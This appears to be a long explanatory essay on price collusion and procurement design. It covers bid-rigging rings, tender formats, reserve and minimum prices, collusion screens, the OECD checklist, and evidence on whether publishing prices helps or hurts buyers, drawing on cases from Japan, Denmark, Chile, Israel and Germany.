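A merger between buyers can also help the other buyers. Suppose three sellers expect future profits worth 900, and the most they can earn on any one order before someone undercuts is 450. Two buyers merge and negotiate a lower price for the same total quantity, which reduces the sellers' future profits to 800. The sellers now have less to lose from a price war, so the most they can earn on any order falls to 400. They may then have to charge the remaining buyers less.

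A buyer that grows by entering a new market also gets a lower price, but it buys more, so the sellers earn more from it overall. If their future profits rise to 1,000, for example, they can earn up to 500 on an order, which may allow them to raise other buyers' prices.

Snyder suggests testing his theory by looking at what other buyers pay after two buyers merge. Their prices should fall if large buyers get discounts because collusion is weaker. If large buyers instead get discounts because they are cheaper to supply or could make the product themselves, other buyers' prices should stay the same or, where the buyers compete, rise (the waterbed effect).

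### Price wars when demand is high

Rotemberg and Saloner looked for evidence in industries where demand had risen sharply. In data from 1947 to 1981, American cement prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to grow more slowly when the economy grew faster. An extra percentage point of economic growth went with cement price growth 0.4 to 0.9 points lower. Economists had commonly believed that price wars broke out in recessions, and F. M. Scherer had given American cement as an example. Rotemberg and Saloner do not consider their result conclusive, partly because cement demand doesn't follow the wider economy exactly and their estimates leave out other influences, such as production capacity.

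In Timothy Bresnahan's study of American carmakers, a model of competition fitted prices best in 1955, when production rose by 45 per cent, while a model of collusion fitted the weaker years before and after. In the 1880s, a railway cartel between Chicago and New York had its worst price wars in 1881, 1884 and 1885. Railways carried more of Chicago's grain in those years than in the others between 1880 and 1886, although the low prices may have attracted the traffic.

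Ice on the Great Lakes gives a better measure of demand, because it forced grain onto the railways whatever they charged. Ice closed the shipping straits for 58 to 69 days between April and December in each of the three price-war years. But it also closed them for 58 days in 1883, when there was no sign of cheating, so this evidence is only suggestive.

None of these cases tests what happens when a buyer deliberately places a larger order, and Linde and colleagues' study of order size in Brazil did not examine collusion.

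### The electrical-equipment conspiracy

Large orders did not prevent one of the best-known American conspiracies. During the 1950s more than 30 manufacturers fixed the prices of electrical equipment sold to power companies, according to an FTC staff report by Lean, Ogur and Rogers (1982), *Competition and Collusion in Electrical Equipment Markets*. The conspiracy covered 20 product lines with combined sales of nearly 2 billion dollars a year. One was steam turbine generators, which cost millions of dollars each and were usually built to order. On the theory so far, sellers should have been strongly tempted to undercut each other for such orders.

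Executives met before the bidding to decide who would win. They rigged supposedly sealed bids and gave each company a fixed percentage of the business (Brooks, *Business Adventures*, 1969). In the "phase of the moon" system, the companies took turns submitting the low bid (*Time*, *The Great Conspiracy*). Five of them met 25 times between November 1958 and October 1959, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *The Legal Side of the Moon* (2017).

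Rotation is harder to sustain than an equal split, so it doesn't by itself explain why the companies could resist undercutting each other on large orders. Frequent meetings probably helped, because they let the companies plan ahead and balance a large contract for one with later contracts for the others.

Sellers are also less tempted to undercut on a large order when they expect others like it. Suppose four sellers with a discount factor of 0.9 together earn 100 on an ordinary order. At the monopoly price, a single order six times as large would earn them 600, twice the amount they can sustain. If an order of that size instead arrives every fourth period, with ordinary orders in between, their future profits are worth about 1,850. They can then sustain a profit of up to 618 on the large order, which is enough to keep the monopoly price. A buyer that adds large orders to its regular ones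 on a predictable schedule can therefore lose the advantage of their size.

Public tenders also made cheating easy to detect. Reason's *The Great Electrical Equipment Conspiracy*, which is sceptical of the case against the manufacturers, points out that opening the sealed bids in effect announced any price cut to the other sellers. Yet the same tenders helped expose the conspiracy. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, complained about identical sealed bids, and the Justice Department began investigating in 1959.

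How much the conspiracy raised prices is still disputed. Manufacturers said that constant cheating had made their agreements useless, and prices did fall sharply in January 1955, during what the industry called a "white sale". The courts generally sided with the power companies. Time's *The High Cost of Price Fixing* reported that one judge ordered General Electric and Westinghouse to pay $16.8 million for overcharging on eleven steam turbine generators bought in 1952. Lean and colleagues also cite an analysis by Ralph Sultan, who doubted that the conspiracy had worked, although one of his simulations put turbine prices 8 or 9 per cent higher with the conspiracy than without it.

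Profits in the eight markets that Lean and colleagues examined did not depend in any obvious way on the size of orders. Makers of turbine generators earned returns of at least 20 per cent in the 1950s, but so did makers of small, standardised electricity meters. The average for all manufacturing was about 11 per cent, and makers of large, custom-built condensers and of mass-produced insulators earned no more than that.

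After the meetings ended, large orders may have become harder for the sellers to manage. Snyder reports that Scherer and Ross include turbine generators in the 1960s among the cases where large, irregular orders weakened tacit collusion. Returns on these generators still averaged at least 20 per cent over the decade, but by the end of it only the meter makers were earning well above the manufacturing average. The companies were also paying damages to their customers by then, so the fall in profits cannot be attributed to undercutting alone.

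## Which tender rules make bid rigging harder?

Economists usually advise a buyer that suspects a ring, meaning a group of bidders who collude, to ask for sealed bids rather than hold an open tender, because a ring can't respond as quickly to a member who cheats when bids are sealed. Rings can still rig sealed bids, as the electrical manufacturers did during the 1950s.

### Open and sealed tenders

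In an open descending tender, bidders see each other's prices and undercut each other until one remains. In a first-price sealed tender, each firm submits one bid without seeing the others, and the lowest bidder wins and receives what it bid. Suppose the buyer's reserve price, the highest price it will accept, is 100. A bidding ring has chosen a firm with a cost of 60 to win, and another member, with a cost of 70, is considering cheating.

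In the open tender, the chosen winner can answer every price cut down to 60. The cheater would lose money below 70, so it gains nothing by undercutting, and the ring can collect the full 100. In the sealed tender, the chosen winner has to commit to a high price, such as 99. The cheater can bid 98 and earn 28, and the others find out too late to stop it.

*Collusion and the Choice of Auction* (Robinson, 1985) suggests that this difference may help explain why sealed bids are so common. The paper discusses auctions in which the bidders buy, such as American government leases of natural resources, but the same logic applies when they sell. In a single sealed tender, the ring in the example cannot hold the price much above 70, because the second firm would rather undercut any higher price.

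The open tender permits collusion but doesn't guarantee it, because the second firm also loses nothing by bidding down to 70. If it does, the buyer pays about 70 under either format. When the same firms meet in many tenders, the profits they expect from later ones can deter them from cheating even if bids are sealed. With a discount factor of 0.8, a member that expects the ring to earn it 10 in every later tender risks losing future profits with a present value of 40, which is more than the 28 it could gain by cheating.

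Experiments give the theory mixed support. Hinloopen, Onderstal and Treuren (2019), in *Cartel stability in experimental first-price sealed-bid and English auctions*, put 144 students into groups of three bidders who knew how much the item was worth to each of them. The students were told of a non-binding agreement that only the bidder with the highest value would enter the auction. They kept to it more often in open auctions, and sealed bids brought the seller more money. A second study, in which the groups stayed together from round to round, had the same result.

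An earlier experiment by Hinloopen and Onderstal found no difference between the formats in how often people agreed to collude or broke the agreement. In another, by Agranov and Yariv, bidders who could pay each other after the auction often drove the price very low, whether or not the winner paid its own bid. The format probably matters most when a ring's main problem is cheating, and less when its members can pay one another to stay loyal.

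A ring can also protect itself by controlling its members' bids, for example by submitting them all itself. *Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2006) shows that such a ring can eliminate competition among its members in both first-price and second-price auctions, even when some bidders don't belong to it. A ring that can only recommend bids can still suppress all competition among members in a second-price auction, which works much like an open one, but not in a first-price auction. There, a high asking price would tempt others to undercut the chosen winner, so the ring needs several members to bid close together. If one member bids 72, for example, the winner has to bid about 71 and cannot ask for 95.

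Cartel members may also cheat through a shill, a separate bidder that secretly acts for them. In Marshall and Marx's analysis, shills make collusion less profitable in first-price auctions but don't affect it in second-price ones. Their later article, *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, argues that in an open auction, the way bidders register and what they learn during the bidding can completely prevent certain kinds of collusion or unintentionally make them easier.

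### Side payments and reserve prices

A ring that wants its lowest-cost member to do the work must first identify that member. If the members ask one another, each has a reason to claim the lowest cost. In *Bidding Rings*, McAfee and McMillan (1992) analysed what a ring can achieve with and without payments between its members.

A ring whose members cannot pay one another can do no better than have everyone submit the same bid. Suppose three members have costs of 60, 70 and 90 and all bid the reserve price of 100. If the buyer picks one at random, the ring's average cost is 73.3 and its average profit is 26.7. Identical bids, such as the tetracycline makers' quotes to the Veterans Administration, may therefore come from such a ring.

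If the members can pay one another and keep newcomers out, they can in effect hold their own auction for the contract. Suppose the losers split the winner's payment equally. The firm with a cost of 70 would earn 30 from the contract, so it stops bidding at 20, where it earns 10 whether it wins or loses. The firm with a cost of 60 pays the 20 and does the work. The ring's total profit rises to 40. The firms with costs of 60 and 90 earn more than they would by bidding identically, and the firm with a cost of 70 earns the same.

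The buyer's best response to a ring of this kind is a lower reserve price. Chassang and Ortner (2018), in *Collusion in Auctions with Constrained Bids*, draw this lesson from McAfee and McMillan and from earlier work by Graham and Marshall (1987). For example, a town might be able to do a job itself for 110, while the lowest cost in the ring is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100. With a reserve price of 100, the ring always does the work and the town pays 100. With a reserve price of 80, the ring accepts 60 per cent of the time and the town does the work itself the other 40 per cent, so the town's average cost is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 110 = 92.

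The town saves money by being willing to turn down a ring that could have done the job for less than 110. It also has to keep its word, because a ring that expects a second tender with a higher reserve price will wait for it. The town also needs a cost estimate that the ring has not influenced. The OECD warns that collusion can distort market research, as it would if ring members gave inflated quotes to an official preparing a tender.

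Many public buyers don't use reserve prices in this way. In the Japanese cities that Chassang and Ortner studied, engineers set the reserve prices by adding up each project's expected costs, and 99 per cent of the auctions produced a winner. In total, the cities paid only 7.5 per cent less than the reserve prices.

### Auctions designed to resist any ring

Some theorists have looked for auctions in which collusion would be unprofitable. In *Collusion via Information Sharing and Optimal Auctions*, Gorelkina (2018) considers collusion in which bidders share information, and calls an auction robust to it if the bidders cannot agree to collude. Other designs, by Pavlov and by Che and Kim, require bidders to pay something before the auction.

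An example shows why advance payments can help. Suppose three firms are equally likely to be the cheapest, and the lowest of their costs averages 65. Before they learn their costs, the buyer charges each of them 10. It then pays 100 to whichever firm does the work and lets the firms decide which one that is. Each firm expects to earn a third of 35, or about 11.7, before the fee, so the fee is worth paying. The buyer's net cost is 70, and the firms cannot raise it by rigging their bids, because the price doesn't depend on bids.

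This arrangement works only if the firms have the cash to pay in advance, trust the buyer to pay the 100, and don't agree among themselves to refuse the fee. The buyer must also know roughly what the work should cost. Che and other colleagues have studied what a seller can do when colluding bidders lack the cash, but the best-tested measures are much simpler changes to ordinary tenders.

### Why a minimum price can lower prices

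A minimum price is the lowest bid a buyer will accept. Governments usually introduce one to keep out firms that bid too little to finish the job properly. It also limits how severely a bidding ring can punish a member that cheats, even though it appears to favour sellers.

Suppose three firms with costs of 60 share contracts at a reserve price of 100. Each earns 13.3 per period on average but could earn almost 40 once by undercutting the others. If a price war then drives the price to 60, collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.67. With a price floor of 75, each firm still earns an average of 5 per period during the price war, and the threshold rises to (40 − 13.3)/(40 − 5) = 0.76.

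In Chassang and Ortner's model, firms' costs vary from one contract to the next, and ring members can pay one another. The ring chooses the highest price at which the losers' combined gain from undercutting is no greater than what the ring as a whole would lose if collusion broke down. Suppose the winner's cost is 60, the losers' costs are 70 and 80, and the ring has 40 to lose. The highest price it can sustain is 95, at which the losers could gain 25 and 15 by undercutting. If a floor on bids makes price wars milder, so that the ring has only 20 to lose, the highest price falls to 85. Adding a third loser with a cost of 75 also lowers the price, to about 88 when the ring has 40 to lose.

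If firms compete, a floor on bids can raise the winning bids above it or leave them unchanged, but it cannot lower them. If those bids fall after a floor is introduced, that is a sign that the firms were colluding and that fear of punishment kept prices up.

Chassang and Ortner tested this with 10,533 auctions for public works in 14 cities in Japan's Ibaraki prefecture between 2007 and 2016. Six of the cities introduced minimum prices during that time, and the researchers compared each with two cities of similar population and density that did not change their rules in the same period. The best data came from Tsuchiura, which introduced a minimum price in October 2009, usually between 75 and 85 per cent of the reserve price.

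They concentrated on winning bids above 80 per cent of the reserve price, because the floor did not directly affect most of these. They estimate that without the floor, a quarter of such bids in Tsuchiura would have been below 93.5 per cent of the reserve price. With the floor, a quarter were below 88.1 per cent. The upper half of the bids did not fall. Across all six cities, winning bids above the 80 per cent mark fell by an average of 2.1 percentage points.

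Frequent bidders' prices fell more than those of occasional bidders, as the theory predicts if the frequent bidders formed the ring. In Tsuchiura, Chassang and Ortner counted the most active quarter of bidders, 82 firms, as frequent bidders. Collusion has involved similar or larger numbers of firms elsewhere. British authorities brought a case against 112 construction firms in 2008, at least 80 of which admitted rigging bids, and a Dutch construction cartel had about 650 members. Large rings may survive by controlling who bids in each auction, since a typical contract in Tsuchiura drew only three or four bidders. If a member bids without permission, the others can bid low enough to leave it no profit. A price floor also makes this punishment harder, and more firms took part in Tsuchiura's auctions after the change.

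There is stronger evidence that floors weakened collusion than that they saved the cities money. When Chassang and Ortner included winning bids below 80 per cent of the reserve price, they found an average fall of 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

A floor that is set too high can also raise the price. In the example with three identical firms, a floor of 75 would raise it by 15 if the firms were already competing. According to Newswise's *How to diminish collusion in public procurement auctions?*, Chassang and Ortner stress that the Japanese floors were high enough to matter but still matched plausible low bids. Their rule of thumb is to set the floor at the lowest winning bid the buyer has seen. In their model, this never raises the price and may lower it if there is a ring. They expect floors that depend on the bids themselves, as in Italy, to be less effective, because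 ring members can lower the floor by bidding low together when they want to punish someone.

### Judging quality as well as price

Another change in Japan made it harder for a ring to decide who would win. The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation buys about 15,000 construction projects a year. Until 2005 it gave nearly every contract to the lowest bidder. It then began to choose the firm with the highest ratio of quality score to price. Engineers awarded the quality points for things such as a plan to reduce traffic disruption, and bidders could not be sure how many they would get.

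Suppose the ring's chosen winner bids 96 and another member submits a cover bid of 100. If the engineers give the winner's plan 104 points and the other plan 109, the ratios of points to price are 1.083 and 1.090, and the cover bid wins. The ring cannot easily tell whether its member was lucky or deliberately submitted a better plan. The sellers in the first section had the same problem when they could not tell whether a rival had undercut them or a customer had bought nothing.

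*Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) found that the average winning bid was 94.7 per cent of the reserve price in lowest-price auctions and 89.5 per cent in scored auctions. If the firms had been competing, scoring should have raised prices, because bidders would have offered better and more expensive work. The ministry did not change how it set reserve prices, so a higher reserve doesn't explain the difference.

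The ministry also opened many tenders to more firms at about the same time, which could have lowered prices by itself. But most of the largest projects had already been open, and their winning bids were also lower under scoring, at 88 rather than 96 per cent of the reserve price. Prices fell even in the remaining lowest-price auctions. Ortner and colleagues interpret this as a sign that scoring had reduced what the ring could expect to earn from future collusion, so it had less to lose.

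The average number of bidders also fell, from 9.5 in lowest-price auctions to 7.5 in scored ones. Some of the missing bidders may have been firms that had only submitted cover bids. A buyer that judged competition by the number of bids would have wrongly concluded that it had weakened.

Subjective scores give officials room to favour a bidder in return for a bribe. The ministry tried to limit this by keeping committee members anonymous during their terms. Ortner and colleagues think scoring suits buyers who worry more about collusion among bidders than about corruption. They also warn that rigid formulas and published proposals could help a ring predict or check the scores.

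### What a buyer can learn from the bids

A buyer can also check the bids it has received for signs of a ring, using statistical tests that economists call screens. Several rely on the fact that a cover bid only has to lose, while a genuine bid has to reflect what the firm could earn by winning.

In studies of highway contracts (1993) and school milk (1999), Porter and Zona compared the bids of suspected ring members with those of other firms, adjusting for observable differences. If other firms' bids rise and fall with their costs but the suspects' losing bids don't, the suspects may not have been trying to win.

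Kawai and Nakabayashi tested for collusion using a rebidding rule in the Japanese ministry's auctions. The ministry keeps its reserve price secret, and if every bid exceeds it, the firms bid again. Suppose the first bids are 103, 104 and 105. If the firms are competing, the second firm should overtake the first in the new round about as often as the third overtakes the second. In a bidding ring, the chosen winner stays in front while the losers change places freely, because their order doesn't matter. Kawai and Nakabayashi found that the second and third bidders swapped places unusually often compared with the first and second, which they regarded as strong evidence of collusion.

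In 2022, Chassang, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner published a screen for collusion that measures how close each bid came to the best rival bid. They found surprisingly few close results in Japanese auctions. If no rival ever bids within 2 per cent of the winner, the winner could have asked for almost 2 per cent more and still won. Competing firms would not keep passing up that money, but members of a ring might leave such a gap to make sure that their chosen firm wins.

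Marshall and Marx's theory predicts that a ring that cannot control its members will produce several bids close together, rather than gaps between bids. A buyer that looks for only one of these patterns could therefore miss a ring that produces the other.

Close results can also point to collusion. When competing firms submit almost the same bid, chance should decide which is lower, so narrow winners and narrow losers should otherwise be similar. Ortner and colleagues applied this test to work the ministry buys every year, such as the upkeep of a flower bed at a dam. In lowest-price auctions, narrow winners were about 51 percentage points more likely than narrow losers to have held the contract the year before. This suggests that the ring had reserved each job for its previous holder.

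When bids were scored on engineers' assessments as well as price, the firm with the slightly lower price was still much more likely to be the previous contract holder. But firms that narrowly won on the combined score were no more likely to be previous holders than firms that narrowly lost. The ring was apparently still trying to choose the winner, and the engineers' scores were making that harder.

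Screens show investigators where to look but don't prove who agreed to what, and a ring that knows about a screen can change its bids to pass it. Screens also require records of losing bids, which many buyers don't keep. Of the 14 cities in Chassang and Ortner's study, eight are only comparison cases, and Tsuchiura had the fullest records of the six that changed their rules. Under the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Fighting Bid Rigging in Public Procurement* (2012, revised 2023), governments should keep databases of winning and losing bids, later changes to contracts, and subcontracts. Competition authorities should have access to this information. It is harder to decide whether rival sellers should see it too, because they could use it to check up on one another.

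### The OECD's checklist

The OECD's 2025 guidelines include a checklist for officials who design tenders. Most of its items correspond to one of the ways a buyer can weaken collusion.

| What the checklist recommends | Why it should make collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Invite as many firms as possible, and not always the same ones; let new firms join approved lists at any time | The ring has to include more firms or risk losing to an outsider |
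| Check bidders' qualifications during the tender, not long before it | Firms have less time to learn who their rivals are and reach an agreement |
| Vary the size and timing of contracts | Undercutting pays more on a large order, and unequal contracts are harder to share out |
| Describe the result needed, not the method or brand | Sellers of substitutes can compete |
| Answer questions online, avoid joint site visits and don't open bids in public | Bidders have fewer chances to meet or to check one another's bids |
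| Ask about owners, subcontractors and purchases from other bidders | The buyer can spot bidders that aren't independent, and possible side payments |
| Consider quality, delivery or service as well as price | Members cannot be sure that a cover bid will lose |
| Keep the reference price secret and reserve the right to cancel | The ring cannot aim for the highest acceptable price, and the buyer keeps its outside option |
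| Require a signed statement that the bid is independent, and explain the penalties and how to report collusion | Cheating the buyer becomes riskier, and a member has more reason to confess |

A reference price is the buyer's own estimate of what the contract should cost. The OECD recommends using one only after thorough market research. It also tells officials not to publish the names and prices they collect during that research, since publishing them would give bidders a list of their competitors and a price to agree on.

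Some of the advice conflicts. Specifications should be clear, so that more firms can bid, but the schedule and quantities should not be predictable. Combining purchases into a larger tender may attract more bidders, but it can shut out small firms. Dividing a contract into lots can let small firms in, but it can also make it easier for a ring to share out the work. An official therefore has to decide whether the greater danger is too few bidders or coordination among them.

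The checklist also advises against rigid rules on the minimum number of bids. If only two firms bid and the buyer automatically starts again, the firms learn that they have little competition and may bid higher the second time. Accepting the result can be better if the two bids have produced a good price.

The list omits Chassang and Ortner's measure, the minimum price. The Japanese ministry's experience supports the recommendation to judge more than price, at least where bidders cannot predict the scores. A precise formula that turns delivery times and warranties into points would also count more than price, but it would not create the same uncertainty for a ring.

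### What stricter rules cost

Sealed first-price tenders can award work to a supplier with higher costs even when nobody colludes. A firm with a cost of 60 that expects weak competition might bid 85, while a firm with a cost of 70 bids 80 and wins. The work then costs 10 more to do than necessary. In an open tender, the lower-cost firm could have responded with a lower bid and would have won at about 70. In the experiment by Hinloopen and colleagues, open auctions were also better at giving the item to the bidder who valued it most, although sealed bids earned the seller more.

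In *At What Cost?*, Palazzotto and Cristi (2026) calculated how far the winner's cost can exceed the lowest available cost. If firms' costs lie between 50 and 100 and the buyer rejects bids above 100, the winner's cost is on average at most 13.5 per cent higher than the lowest. If the buyer accepts bids of any size, it can be almost twice the lowest cost. When bids are very large, differences in cost hardly affect them, so an expensive supplier may be almost as likely to win as a cheap one. These are worst cases, but they give a buyer a reason to set a maximum price even if it doesn't suspect collusion.

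A buyer that sets its maximum price too low may reject the cheapest supplier and have to use a more expensive alternative. This matters less when the buyer really would be willing to postpone the work or do it itself, but a town that must repair a bridge before winter cannot credibly threaten to wait.

Rules meant to protect the buyer can also keep out the newcomers that a ring fears most. Suppose preparing a bid costs 2, and a newcomer has a one in five chance of winning a contract that would earn it 12. Its expected gain of 2.4 exceeds the cost, so it bids. If the buyer also demands a bank guarantee that costs 1, the total cost rises to 3 and the newcomer stays away. The ring's members may readily accept the same expense, because they know in advance which of them will win. The OECD therefore advises buyers to avoid excessive guarantees and experience requirements, use standard forms, and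 allow enough time for bids.

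## Should buyers publish the prices they pay?

When a town publishes what it paid to resurface a road, it helps other towns judge whether their own contractors charge too much, which can strengthen competition. But publication can also weaken competition, because it helps paving firms find out sooner when a rival has secretly undercut them.

If the other sellers take T periods to discover a price cut, the undercutter earns almost π in each of those periods. Slow discovery therefore has the same effect as infrequent orders, and collusion holds only if δ^T ≥ 1 − 1/N. When three sellers share 90 a month and δ is 0.95 per month, each seller's share is worth 600 today. A seller that undercuts earns less than that if the others find out after one month (90) or three months (257), but slightly more if they take eight months (606).

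Undercutting is also profitable only if buyers notice the lower price. Suppose three petrol stations together earn 90 per period and δ is 0.6, so colluding is worth 75 to each station. Half the drivers compare prices, and the rest divide equally among the stations. A station that undercuts the others sells to two thirds of all drivers and earns 60 per period. If its rivals take two periods to notice, it earns 60 + 0.6 × 60 = 96, and collusion fails. If a website lets rivals notice after one period, it earns 60, and collusion holds. But if the website also leads more than three quarters of drivers to compare prices, one period of undercutting earns more than 75, and collusion fails.

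### Concrete prices in Denmark

A Danish law of 1990 aimed to promote competition through the greatest possible transparency. In October 1993 Denmark's Competition Council decided to publish the prices builders actually paid for ready-mixed concrete. Sellers posted list prices but negotiated confidential discounts, and the council hoped that better-informed builders would shop around. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) examines what followed.

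The council collected invoice prices from 18 of Denmark's 115 production sites, seven in and around Copenhagen, six in the Aarhus region and five in Northern Jutland. It chose two standard grades, a weaker one for house foundations and a stronger one for staircases. For each site it published the list price, the average price and the average of the five lowest prices, usually about three months after the sales. The first figures, for January 1994, appeared on 8 April.

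The average price of the two grades rose by 19 per cent between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by 1.9 per cent. The average price then levelled off. At four sites in and around Aarhus, the price of the weaker grade jumped by 20 to 25 per cent between April and July, soon after the first publication. Early on, the sites' prices differed from their average by up to 30 per cent. By the end they were within about 2 to 4 per cent of it, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

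Local markets were small because a lorry can carry mixed concrete for only about two hours. Typically, fewer than five sites could serve a given customer. The two largest producers, Unicon and 4K, had plants in Aarhus about two kilometres apart. The council's figures came from invoices. The producers would have struggled to gather such reliable figures through their trade association, since a seller that gives secret discounts has a reason to misreport them.

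Albaek and colleagues considered whether a recovery in demand could explain the rise. Construction was emerging from a deep recession. Concrete production grew by almost 20 per cent in 1994 but remained below its 1991 level. The industry did not seem short of capacity either. In 1987 it had produced over 50 per cent more than in 1994 while using about 41 per cent of its production capacity and 62 per cent of its delivery capacity. Wages and energy prices barely moved in 1994, and cement became cheaper.

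Regional differences also fit the explanation that publication helped sellers watch one another. Prices rose less in Northern Jutland, where many sites may have been local monopolies with no close rival to watch, and in Copenhagen, where the council covered only half the sites.

The evidence would be stronger if the council had chosen at random which regions' prices to publish. Albaek and colleagues had no prices from other regions, and the council refused them access to its data from before 1994. They could not rule out that prices in January 1994 were unusually low, perhaps because of a price war that was about to end anyway. Published prices rose far more than the average value of all Danish concrete, which suggests that publication was the cause. But sellers may have moved some of their discounts to grades that the council did not cover, in which case the rise in published prices overstates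 builders' losses.

The price data also cannot show that the sellers coordinated. For example, a seller with a cost of 60 per customer and ten customers who each pay 100 could earn 30 by secretly offering an eleventh customer a price of 90. If the other ten would see that price and demand it too, the seller would lose 100 in revenue from them, so it would not make the offer, whatever its rivals were doing.

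The council stopped publishing in December 1996. It acknowledged that list prices and actual prices had moved closer together only because actual prices had risen. Albaek and colleagues also cite two studies that concluded that American rail freight rates rose after Congress required railways to disclose their contract terms.

### Petrol stations and supermarkets

Later researchers had better data, including prices from before publication. In 2012 Chile began requiring petrol stations to post price changes on a government website within 15 minutes of making them at the pump. The website covered the Santiago region from March and the whole country by July, so Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, could compare areas that had joined with areas that had not. He found that margins (the retail price minus taxes and the wholesale price) rose by about 9 per cent on average.

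Margins rose by around 12 per cent in the poorest areas but fell by 4 per cent in the richest. Luco's data from a price-comparison app suggest that drivers' searches explain the difference, since margins were lower where drivers searched most. This part of the evidence is weaker, because the prices drivers expect may affect how much they search.

Publishing prices had the opposite effect in Israeli supermarkets. From May 2015 the large chains had to publish the price of every item online. *Price Transparency, Media and Informative Advertising* (Ater and Rigbi, 2019) compared prices in their shops with four control groups: the same products in the chains' online shops, products whose prices a consumer organisation already published, and products in drugstores and small grocers that the law exempted. Prices in the chains' shops fell by 4 to 5 per cent relative to these groups, mainly in the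 more expensive chains. Shoppers hardly used the new comparison websites, but journalists used the data for price surveys, and discount chains quoted the surveys in their advertisements.

Germany introduced a register of fuel prices in 2013 that supplies comparison apps with every price change as it happens. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023), in *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, compared German stations with French ones and found that the register lowered petrol prices by about 2.7 per cent and diesel prices by about 1.8 per cent. The same stations sell both fuels, so differences between sellers cannot explain the smaller effect on diesel. Diesel drivers probably had less to learn from the register, because they drove almost twice as far each year as petrol drivers and were already reporting more prices to apps before it began.

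Horvath (2019), in *Germany's Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*, likewise found that margins fell, by 1 to 2 cents a litre. But an earlier study by Dewenter and colleagues found that German prices rose. Horvath suggests that this study covered so long a period that other changes in the market could have affected prices.

The length of the period is probably only part of the explanation. In *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets*, Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025) used data from 2005 to 2018 and found that the register lowered German prices by 2 to 3 cents a litre. Like Montag and colleagues, they gave more weight to comparison stations or countries whose earlier prices moved like Germany's, so the choice of comparison may matter as much as the period. They found that transparency rules had no notable effect in France. In Austria, a law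 on fuel pricing first lowered petrol prices, but later transparency measures raised them.

Sellers can also take years to learn to coordinate using published prices. Luco cites research by Byrne and de Roos on Perth, Australia, where petrol stations had to report the next day's prices to the authorities. The stations took twelve years to learn to coordinate through this system, so a study that ended after two years would have missed it.

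German stations also adapted by changing their prices frequently, more than 20 times a day by early 2026, which made it hard for drivers to know when to buy. That April the government limited stations to one price increase a day, at noon. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) estimates that petrol margins then rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, with no significant change for diesel. The study covers only four weeks during an energy crisis and has no control group, so it is weak evidence that predictable prices help sellers coordinate.

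### Why the results differ

One important difference between the German and Danish cases is how much sellers already knew about their rivals' prices. Germany's large oil companies already had their stations report local rivals' prices several times a day, so they learned little from the register. In Denmark, publication revealed discounts that had been secret. Montag attributes the rise in Danish prices to this, and he expects publication to help most when buyers know little, sellers already know a lot and at least three sellers compete.

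Buyers also have to use what they learn, directly or through someone else. *The Effects of Mandatory Disclosure of Supermarket Prices* (2018), an earlier version of Ater and Rigbi's study, reported that prices fell less in shops and for products where shoppers had probably been searching more already. This matches the difference between petrol and diesel in Germany. But publishing prices does not always help where people lack information. In Chile's poorer areas, drivers made little use of the website. In Germany, prices could fall further when local radio stations began to announce the cheapest places to fill up.

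The number of sellers explains less. Montag and colleagues found slightly larger price falls where stations had more competitors, while Luco found no significant relationship. Five chains accounted for 63 per cent of Israeli supermarket sales in 2011, yet prices fell, especially in shops with little local competition. Concentration may matter more when sellers can easily agree on a price, which is simpler for two producers of standard concrete than for chains that sell thousands of products.

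### Publishing the results of public tenders

Publishing prices mainly helps other buyers, who learn what they might pay, and citizens who want to check that officials are honest. A town can compare the bids it receives without publishing anything. Suppose a town official gives a road contract to a friend's firm for 120 when another firm had offered the same work for 100. If the town publishes the winning price, the losing firm can see that it lost to a higher bid.

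Publishing prices can also help a bidding ring detect cheating by its members, although the ring may not need the prices to do so. If the members have agreed that firm A will win a road-resurfacing contract and firm B wins instead, A knows that somebody has cheated, even if the town hides the price, because everyone can see who is doing the work. Secrecy protects a cheater better when the ring cannot be sure why its chosen firm lost, for instance because outsiders also bid or the buyer scores quality unpredictably. It also works better for goods such as medicines, which a hospital can order without its other suppliers noticing.

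Whether to publish therefore depends on what sellers would learn. Suppose corruption adds 50 to the price of one contract in ten, and publication would halve the number of corrupt awards. Publication then saves the town an average of 2.5 per contract. If it also lets a ring raise its usual price from 95 to 100, the town loses 5 per contract and is better off keeping its prices secret. But if the ring already knows the results, secrecy only loses the town the 2.5 saving. As with the German register, publication does least harm when sellers are already well informed.

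### Delays, averages and losing bids

A buyer can try to compromise by publishing late. The Danish council's three-month delay did not prevent prices from rising, and in the example with three sellers and monthly orders, the delay would have to be eight months. The delay also has to be longer than the time between tenders. If a town buys road salt every October and publishes the price in April, the sellers learn of any price cut well before they bid again.

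Prices published after a long delay still allow auditors and journalists to investigate corruption, since an overpriced contract remains suspicious a year later. They are less useful to a losing bidder that wants to challenge the award before the work begins.

An average price hides individual discounts, but the Danish council published a separate average for each site, so rivals could still see who was charging less. If a seller fills ten equal orders, nine at 100 and one at 90, its own average is 99. If four other sellers of the same size charge 100 throughout, the average across all five is 99.8, and those four cannot tell who gave the discount. With only two sellers, a joint average does not hide either one's price from the other. If they sell equal amounts and the average is 95, a seller that charged 100 knows that the other charged 90.

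Austria uses a different compromise for petrol. According to Jung and colleagues, it publishes prices only for the cheaper half of stations, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs. This would not help in a tender, because the lowest bid is the one a bidding ring most wants to see.

A public buyer could instead publish the winner and the price but withhold the losers' names and bids. This would make it harder for a ring to check whether members had submitted the cover bids they promised, or whether someone had bid without permission. But citizens could no longer see whether an official had rejected a cheaper offer. An honest losing bidder could still complain if its own bid was lower than the published price, but a member of a ring would have no reason to.

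Auditors and competition authorities would therefore still need the full records, in databases like those the OECD recommends. This approach depends on officials keeping the records confidential. If an official leaks the losing bids to the ring, its members can monitor one another, and the public still lacks the information to check the officials' work.

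## Should a buyer split a contract between suppliers?

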